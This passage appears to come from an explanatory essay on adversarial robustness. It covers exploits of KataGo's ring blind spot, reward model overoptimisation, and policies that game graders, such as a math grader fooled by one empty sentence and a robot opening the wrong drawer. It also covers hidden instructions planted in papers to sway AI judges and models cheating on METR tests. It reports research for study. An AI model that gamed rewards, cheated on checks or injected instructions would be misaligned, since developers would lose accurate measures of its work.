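- worst-case skill: the lowest P(program beats o), for any opponent o that an attacker can find

KataGo was superhuman by the first measure, but by the second it scored below 3% at 4,096 visits. A better adversary could only have lowered that score.

### What KataGo misjudges

A player captures a group of connected stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. In a typical game, the adversary sets up a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring, fills its liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

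KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo's position has become hopeless.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* summarises Wu's explanation that KataGo learned a method of counting liberties that works for branching groups but fails for rings. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board mostly exchanges information with its neighbours. A simple way to count liberties in such a network is to pass running totals along the stones. Each total stops at the end of a line of stones, but in a ring the totals can go round again and include the same liberties two or three times. A ring with six liberties might then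 look as safe as a line with 12 or 18.

There is good evidence that the ring shape matters. Wu found many positions in which KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer but differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the activity in much the same places. This evidence doesn't establish that the network counts liberties as Wu describes, and he was a little over 70% confident in the general account.

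Wu also estimated that large rings in real danger arise in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so a value head could misjudge all of them and lose almost no accuracy. Self-play was unlikely to expose the fault, because an opponent with the same value head also rates the ring as safe and has no reason to attack it. KataGo's published ratings have a similar limitation because they are based on about two million games between KataGo networks. According to KataGo's training site, they may be slightly inflated for that reason.

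### More search, other programs and human attackers

Searching further ahead helps KataGo, because a long enough search will reach the capture itself, but the improvement is slow. The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at 10 million, which is about 2,400 times as much search. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be luck, but the overall decline is clear. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

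The likely reason is that the search depends on the same value head. If the capture is too many moves ahead, the search stops before reaching it, at positions that the value head wrongly rates as winning.

Other Go programs share this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but an amateur-strength opponent should win almost none, and this one also planned its moves as if it were playing KataGo. Wu tried ring positions on these two programs and a third, and all three misjudged them badly.

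People can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against several leading programs. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises readers to start filling the ring's liberties even when the race looks unwinnable, because the program will often play elsewhere instead of defending.

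### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, after learning of the attack, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. The first alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The second replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which information can pass directly between any two points on the board. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. Some of the results are below, including a 65,536-visit figure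 from the team's own summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Program under attack | Type of attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
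| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, predicting that it can take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as an input, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions hardly depended on the rule. The same shape is common and usually harmless. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

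The defences made attacks harder. The program trained for nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had trained against, and the long-ring attack on it almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. But that attack took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. Another adversary, which took 26% as much computation as the program, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

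Training on one kind of ring did not reliably teach the programs about the others, although a person who understands the danger to one ring has little trouble with the rest. Wu points out that rings vary in many ways, including size, the liberties of the surrounding groups and whether the stones inside can survive. An adversary stops exploring once it finds one winning combination, so each round of training may fix only a small part of the weakness.

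Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. A defender that could keep learning after each loss might therefore do well, but a program that stays fixed while someone trains against it doesn't have this advantage. The researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

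The transformer result suggests that the weakness isn't caused by convolutional networks alone. The transformer program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

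A network's design may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from human games. When play started from positions that already contained rings, the original adversary's attack succeeded 70.4% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and new adversaries defeated the earlier defences.

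Work on KataGo's blind spots continued through 2025, according to the project's *Extra Networks* page, which also describes Go networks in general as relatively weak in positions with very large groups or races to capture. The project released stronger networks in March and April 2026 and transformer networks that summer. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, credits the transformer networks with fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. These announcements do not include results against newly trained adversaries, so the published win rates describe KataGo up to May 2024 and may not apply to the current version.

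### Whether a Go program is a fair test

KataGo does more than classify positions, so its losses could come from how it chooses moves or searches. But the evidence suggests they come mainly from its value head, which rates lost positions as almost certain wins, and more search makes KataGo harder to beat.

A more important difference is that the adversary is optimised to make KataGo lose, not just to find high scores. KataGo's own search does optimise for high scores, because it favours moves that lead to positions the value head rates highly. If the value head overrates rings, the search will tend to build them and leave them undefended. This seldom causes trouble in ordinary games, because dangerous rings are rare even though KataGo optimises the value head's ratings at every move. The Go results therefore show that serious errors can survive in a superhuman evaluator and that a search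 for those errors can find them. They are much weaker evidence that a search for high scores would reach such errors without an opponent's help.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Amateurs beat the adversary, but it had trained against KataGo, not against people. Nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human professional, so professionals' worst-case skill is unknown.

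Some people conclude from the attack that Go programs were never superhuman, as the title of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests. If "superhuman" means that no person can beat the program, they are right about the versions that people beat. But this demanding standard almost settles the original question by definition, because a program would have to be robust against every human strategy to count as superhuman.

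There is strong evidence that KataGo is superhuman in the usual sense. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), but he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He still lost the first game. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

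Shin had studied KataGo for months, but the reports describe conventional fights and careful defence of territory, with no sign of the ring attack. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to win this way. Pelrine, using the ring attack against an earlier version of KataGo, could give the program a nine-stone head start and still win.

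## Reward models and AI judges as targets of training

Researchers found KataGo's errors with rings by training an opponent to beat it. Chatbot training is closer to Hibbard's design because it needs no opponent. Developers train one model to recognise answers that people like, then train a second model to produce answers that the first scores highly. Nobody in this process is looking for the first model's mistakes, so if the second model learns to exploit them, the search for high scores is enough to explain it.

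### How developers train against a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a reward model to predict them. This is usually another language model, changed so that it gives each answer a single score, r. The scores of answers A and B turn into a prediction as follows:

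P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. The loss is −log of the probability the reward model gave the person's choice. It is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B, so a surprising choice leads to a larger correction. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 5 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's score.

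Developers then usually freeze the reward model and train the first language model, now called the policy, against it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the program compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last is 4 points above the average of the rest and the first is about 2.7 below. The program adjusts the policy to make the last answer more likely and the first less likely, then moves on to new prompts.

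Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how policies exploit their rewards, give the quantity that training maximises:

average r − λ × KL(policy ‖ original model).

The second term penalises drift from the original model's behaviour, and λ sets its weight. The survey also covers two common variations. In one, an AI judge replaces the people who compare answers. In the other, the reward comes from a verifier, such as a program that tests whether code runs correctly.

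Hibbard's 2001 proposal had the same two stages, with happiness in place of approval. A reward model's task is easier than his recogniser's because it only has to compare pieces of text, and developers can stop the training and inspect the results. But "a good answer" is a vaguer class than "a smile", which makes the reward model's task harder in that respect.

Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a reward model, but without training a policy. The original model generates n answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

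### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can push either method before the answers get worse. This would take an enormous number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

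In this design the gold score is the right label by definition, so the researchers could read it off for any answer, however strange.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. An answer that outscores a share u of the original model's answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as common, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives

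KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The best of 10 answers is therefore at a distance d of about 1.2, the best of 1,000 at 2.4 and the best of 60,000 at 3.2. Two simple curves fitted the gold score R, measured from its starting level:

- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how strongly the improvement reverses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Beyond those points, the gold model would score the answers below those of the unoptimised policy.

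The researchers chose these formulas for their fit to the data rather than deriving them from theory. But they settled on the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so for the larger values it was a real prediction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

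Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike the ones the proxy learned from. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only slow the score's rise, as in the earlier example of the noisy classifier. But if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments, the researchers did see policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Their explanation is plausible, though they did not test it separately.

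### What a larger reward model gained

The gold score reached a higher peak with larger proxies because β shrank smoothly as they grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the extra parameters mainly weakened the gold score's eventual decline.

The gain can be large for a search of limited size. On the best-of-n curve, halving β with α fixed doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. A peak at the best of 100 answers would move to the best of about 5 million.

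More training data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger proxies predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. The results also gave weak evidence that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their sizes. This supports Hibbard's side, since it would make an ordinary test score a fair guide to how well a proxy withstands optimisation.

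A larger reward model did not change the shape of the curve. As long as β is above zero, both formulas predict that the gold score will eventually fall without limit. No experiment can confirm that the fall has no limit, but experiments repeatedly showed the score falling.

The researchers thought a policy with 6 billion parameters might exploit the proxy faster than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. They compared only these two sizes and warn that the curves may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward.

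The gold model also makes the results look better than they would if people judged the answers, because it is a network of the same family as the proxies and any mistake they share counts as correct. The experiment does not show what happens when people themselves approve of answers that only look good.

### Reward models of three sizes under attack

Newer reward models learn from far more data, but their robustness has not risen steadily with model size. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong open reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. They used 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones that the models had ranked correctly. A search then edited each bad answer until it outscored the good one or the search reached 512 steps, trying 256 versions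 at each step. In a separate test, they added an unrelated sentence to the good answer and counted how often its score went up. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and repeated or swapped words | 86.0 | 57.3 | 84.0 |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 86.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 95.0 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
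| Unrelated sentence added to the good answer | 0.46 | 0.56 | 2.01 |

The middle-sized model, with 3 billion parameters, resisted the first three attacks best, and the largest did worst when an unrelated sentence was added. There was only one model of each size, so the middle model's good result could be an accident of training. The attacks also produce garbled text that a policy under a drift penalty would seldom write, so these figures do not contradict Gao and colleagues' curves. Still, all three models were vulnerable to a determined search, despite training on 26 million comparisons and ranking the answers correctly before the attacks.

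### Graders that score each step of a solution

Some developers use graders that score every step of a mathematical solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, with such a grader's scores as the only reward. They tracked the share of problems the model actually solved.

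During training with a 1.5-billion-parameter grader from Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 out of 1, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. To find out what the grader was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the model before training and 0.641 after, but rewording cut the latter to 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style. The rest remained after rewording but came with few additional correct answers.

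A 7-billion-parameter grader from Qwen did worse. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This grader checks for wrong steps and scores a solution by its worst step, so a sentence with no mathematics, and therefore no wrong step, scores well. As with Yudkowsky's wired faces, whether this is a false positive depends on the intended label. It is one if the label is "good solution" but not if the label is "contains no error".

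The Qwen grader had looked like the safer of the two in another test, in which the researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The tokens they found raised the small Skywork grader's average score on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The same search barely raised the score from a 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader and lowered the score from the Qwen grader. The Qwen grader's resistance to this token search did not carry over to the policy's search, even though the policy was small and had not been designed to attack anything.

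The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect. The problems were far too hard for the policy, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and exploiting the grader was much easier than solving the problems. A policy that often solved its problems would give training more correct solutions to reinforce.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Training can also increase both successes and failures that exploit the reward model's mistakes. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer in a set. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera images to estimate the probability that the robot has done what its instructions asked. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. Failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers rewarded actual completion,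 as measured by the simulator, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, since it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time on the untrained robot's attempts. But most of those failures achieved little, which made them easy to score low. When the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Robometer's recommended training method ends an attempt once the model predicts success with high confidence. In one set of trials, this test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes.

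The mathematics of the drift penalty explains the joint rise. The policy that best balances reward against drift makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to

e^(r/λ).

In an invented example, 17% of a robot's attempts succeed and score 0.8, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.7, and the remaining 69% achieve nothing and score 0.2. With λ at 0.5, successes rise to 35% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, both at the expense of the attempts that achieve nothing. With λ at 0.05, successes reach 90% and wrong-drawer failures fall to 10%. If the two higher scores are swapped, so that the wrong drawer gets 0.8, successes still rise with λ at 0.5, to 29%, and the training seems to be going well. With λ at 0.05, however, the robot opens the wrong drawer 86% of the time. Rising success early in training therefore does not show which kind of attempt scores highest.

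Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. They used the untrained robot's attempts to predict which of three arrangements of the cubes would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but not in the other two.

They fixed this by rendering the images again with every object that the instructions did not mention back in its starting place, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. The table shows how policies trained in simulation then performed on a real robot arm, as a percentage of 120 trials each.

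| Training signal | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Actual completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 18.3 | 10.8 |

The repair worked without new labels, and it covers every object the instructions leave out. But someone first had to notice this kind of mistake, and the repair would not help with a robot that opens the right drawer but breaks it.

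### AI judges and automatic checks

An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade work. The best current ones are hard to sway with simple tricks. For the Wharton School report *This is an Excellent Paper* (2026), Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues hid instructions in papers to raise their grades and ran about 40,000 grading trials. The instructions had a negligible effect on most leading models. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to wordy instructions near the beginning or middle of longer papers, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was highly susceptible.

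This is a clear gain from capability, of the kind Hibbard expected. But the test used tricks that people had thought of in advance, and did not search for the text each grader scored highest. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that AI judges, even some leading models of the time, often accepted a lone punctuation mark or an empty opening phrase as a correct answer. The phrases resemble the sentence that the Qwen grader gave full marks.

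Programs that check results automatically can also accept the wrong thing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, a factor of more than 20, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not regard these figures as robust. They come from a test rather than from training, but developers who trained a model on a score that counted cheating as success would reinforce the cheating.

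### Retraining on new outputs

The most natural remedy is the one that Christiano proposed for strange inputs in general, which is to keep collecting the policy's latest answers, have people judge them, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if developers split a distance d into k equal rounds and train a fresh reward model for each:

R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k).

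This is k times the gain from a single round of length d/k. The formula therefore implies that ten rounds, each stopped at its peak, would improve the answers ten times as much as one. Gains can't keep growing like this indefinitely. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant, although each round starts from a better policy with less left to gain. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. They also point out that retraining does not address the errors that α reflects, such as ordinary noise.

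Fully retraining a reward model takes a lot of resources, so Huang and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer. It updates only a small part of the reward model after each step and gives the model information about the policy's internal state. On AlpacaEval 2, a standard comparison of chatbot answers, this raised the policy's win rate by 5.2% to 8.0%. But no person judges the new answers; the method treats the ones that the reward model already scores highest and lowest as the better and the worse answer. If the top answer is a false positive, the update reinforces the mistake.

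Developers also have to decide when a grader needs retraining, and the obvious check can mislead them. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks with two requirements, such as a school mathematics problem whose answer must be correct and must also appear in a box. Suppose one grader checks only for the box and never makes a mistake. To audit it, the developers measure how often a fully successful answer outscores a failed one. It always does if the failed answer has no box. If the failed answer has a box but the wrong number, the two scores are equal, which counts as half. The audit result is therefore

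1 − q/2,

where q is the share of failed answers that do have a box. As the policy learned to use boxes, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, and the perfect grader's result fell from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than chance. A real grader in the same experiment fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still recognised a missing box almost perfectly.

Developers who trust the audit will then retrain a grader that already works. The latest answers nearly all have boxes, so they contain almost no examples of the fault the grader is supposed to catch. In an experiment with heart-trace (ECG) data, retraining on such outputs made graders worse at recognising faults in other models' outputs, and more faulty results got through. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this.

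Another option is adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues applied four kinds together to a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The success rate of typing errors fell from 93% to 63% and that of gradient-guided swaps from 95% to 65%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time. An AI judge preferred chatbots trained against adversarially trained reward models slightly more often than chatbots trained against ordinary ones (46% to 40% in one comparison, with the rest ties).

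How robust a hardened model looks depends on the strength of the attack. The same team trained a search-ranking model to resist typing errors. An attack using a modest search fooled it 9% of the time, and one using a larger search fooled it 78% of the time.

### Combining several judges

If different judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should protect against most of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much this helps. Suppose each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

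σ² × (1 + (J − 1) × ρ) / J.

Averaging the scores of ten judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges cuts it only to 55%, and no number of judges can cut it below half. Judges trained on similar data from similar starting points are likely to have correlated errors. According to Afrin and Shihab, earlier experiments found that ensembles often reduce overoptimisation, especially if their members already differ before reward training begins, but that policies can still exploit mistakes the members share.

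For light-tailed errors, they also prove a limit on how much quality a best-of-K search can lose by trusting the average score. The limit grows with

√(variance × log K).

Squaring the number of candidates, K, doubles log K, so halving the variance exactly offsets it. With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, an unlimited number of judges would give a search through a million answers the same guarantee that a single judge gives a search through a thousand. This gain is useful, but it is the most that judges of the same kind can provide.

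Disagreement among AI judges cannot reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates a certain kind of answer by one point, the scores are the same as if those answers were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases. Developers need an outside measure of quality, or an assumption to take its place.

### Penalties for drifting

The penalty in the training objective is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it only had the effect of stopping training early. At a given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty's weight, while the proxy score was higher with a penalty than without one. They caution that this result may depend on details of their training set-up.

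Distance from the original behaviour is also a poor sign of whether something has gone wrong. Luo and colleagues' robots ended up about as far from it whether or not they had learned to open the wrong drawer. A KL penalty also has theoretical gaps when errors are heavy-tailed, though other measures of distance can guarantee an improvement if the search is limited.

Stopping early works well if developers know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they could check against a gold model at every step. Developers without one have to ask people to rate new answers during training, and they will see the peak only if those people can tell when the answers start to get worse.

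## Human judgement as the standard of correct classification

Saying that a classifier is wrong means comparing its answer with a correct one. The rules of Go determine the correct answer for KataGo, and measuring distance determines it for the two spheres. Most image experiments have no such rule. If a network labels a picture of noise as a cat, the label is wrong because people can see that the picture doesn't show a cat, so the finding of an error is only as reliable as people's judgement.

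Zack Davis observes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a program can't identify adversarial examples on its own. It can search for images that raise the loss, but a person has to look at the result and decide whether it still shows, say, a dog.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that if "mistake" meant disagreeing with people, people could never make one. Arithmetic determines whether a number is prime, for example, and people in a hurry would often get it wrong. The correct label for an altered photograph is harder to define, because the photograph no longer records a real scene. As a working rule, Elsayed and colleagues treat the label people gave the original photograph as correct, as long as the change is too small to turn it into a picture of something else.

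### Brief glimpses and small changes

Under this rule, the researchers could test whether attacks on networks also fool people. They showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flickering patterns that interfere with further processing in the brain. The participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The attack changed colour values by up to 32 of the 255 steps to fool ten networks, some of them fitted with a layer that blurs images as the eye does. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The upside-down pattern was equally strong but almost never fooled a network.

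People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on them than on unaltered pictures, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the controls. The attack also influenced which mistake people made. When the researchers altered a picture of, say, an aeroplane to look more like a dog to the networks, and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers, people chose "dog" more than half the time, which poor picture quality alone would not cause.

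People generally named the pictures correctly when they had no time limit, so Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the hurried viewers had been wrong. The experiment doesn't show why extra time helps. People who look for longer may truly be more robust, or they may have weaknesses that an attack designed on these networks doesn't exploit.

Several of the same researchers later removed the time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with almost 400 people each. Participants could look at two altered copies of one photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, an attack had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants chose which looked more like a cat. The photograph might show an omelette, so neither answer was obviously right.

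When the attack changed no colour value by more than two steps, people picked the copy it was meant to favour 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to design the attack picked that copy 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with larger changes, up to 16 steps. Asking about the other class changed which copy people chose, so they weren't just picking the clearer one.

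These biases are reliable but small, and people still made few errors when naming the object in a single altered picture. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks both respond to faint statistical patterns in natural images. That fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that fragile features carry real information, although people evidently give them much less weight.

### Attacks that change what people report

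Attacks on robust networks affect people far more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared an ordinary network with versions that had gone through adversarial training. They measured the size of a change as

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²),

where δᵢ is the change to one of the picture's 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart on this measure, and the attacks in the main tests could move a picture by up to 30. Spread evenly, a change of 30 shifts each colour value by about 20 of the 255 steps. That is well above the usual limit of eight, but random changes of the same size don't affect people's answers.

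The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Attacks on the ordinary network barely affected their answers. With attacks on a network trained to withstand changes of up to 3, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no such effect. In follow-up tests, the disruption varied little across viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

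People were still harder to fool than the networks. It typically took about twice as large a change to alter people's answers as often as those of a second robust network of the same type.

Forced choices can exaggerate how much people and networks agree. Gaziv and colleagues also started some attacks from pure noise. Their participants, like a standard image classifier, had no "none of these" option, and they chose the target animal 70% of the time even though the pictures often looked unconvincing. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can reliably anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that much of this agreement comes from educated guesses based on superficial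 features such as colour. When they controlled for which images and answer options were used, agreement fell almost to chance.

Guesswork is a less convincing explanation for people's answers to the attacked photographs. A dog is easy to recognise in an unaltered photograph. The attacks on the ordinary network were also just as large, but they barely changed people's answers.

### Better networks or fallible people

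Suppose a photograph of a dog is altered until both a robust network and most people call it a bird. Whether they are wrong depends on whether the correct label is still "dog", as it is under the rule Elsayed and colleagues used, or whatever people now see. Elsayed and colleagues defended their rule on the grounds that people with unlimited time still saw the original object. Gaziv and colleagues' participants had at most 0.8 seconds, so their answers don't show which label is correct.

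Davis considers a classifier robust if its answer changes only when a person's would, and he emphasises that the networks recognise nearly the same animals that people do. Bartoldson and colleagues' study of small photographs partly supports him, since people also failed to give the original label to many of the altered pictures that fooled the best network.

Wei Dai, commenting on Davis's essay, takes the same result as evidence that people aren't fully robust either, so their labels for strange situations could reflect their own blind spots. Dai doubts that more adversarial training would solve this. He thinks people would have to work out what good philosophical reasoning consists of, then use the answer to find and correct their own errors. He doesn't say how they would do this.

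Both men could be right, because a network can come closer to human perception by acquiring some of its faults. Davis's interpretation is more natural for pictures of animals, because once an attack has altered a photograph, there may be little more to being "a picture of a bird" than looking like one to people. Dai's concern matters more when the label describes something beyond appearance, such as whether a smiling person is happy.

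The experiments also can't show how much an attack could change human judgement. Nobody can compute gradients through a living brain, so researchers design attacks on networks and hope they also work on people. Gaziv and colleagues therefore regard their results as lower bounds. The worst case for human vision is unknown, as it is for professional Go players.

### Whether more human-like networks are more robust

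If robust networks process images more as people do, perhaps making networks more human-like would make them robust. Some earlier work suggested this, including an experiment that used recordings from mouse brains to guide a network's training. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested the idea on 144 image models.

They used 105 tests of three broad kinds. Some compare a model's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, some compare its answers with people's, and the rest measure its accuracy on ordinary, distorted or unusual pictures. They then measured robust accuracy with a standard set of attacks, at perturbation limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average score accounts for.

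| Average score | Quarter of a step | Half a step | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to people's answers | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on test pictures | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The connection was weak under the mildest attack and had almost disappeared at one step, only an eighth of the usual limit. Individual tests predicted robustness better. Models tended to be more robust if they respond to textures as primate brains do, or if they classify an object by its shape when its shape and texture conflict.

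Those results suggest features worth building into a network, but they need confirmation. The comparison involved 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance if no real relationship existed. Some of the models had also gone through adversarial training, which could have changed both their robustness and their response to texture.

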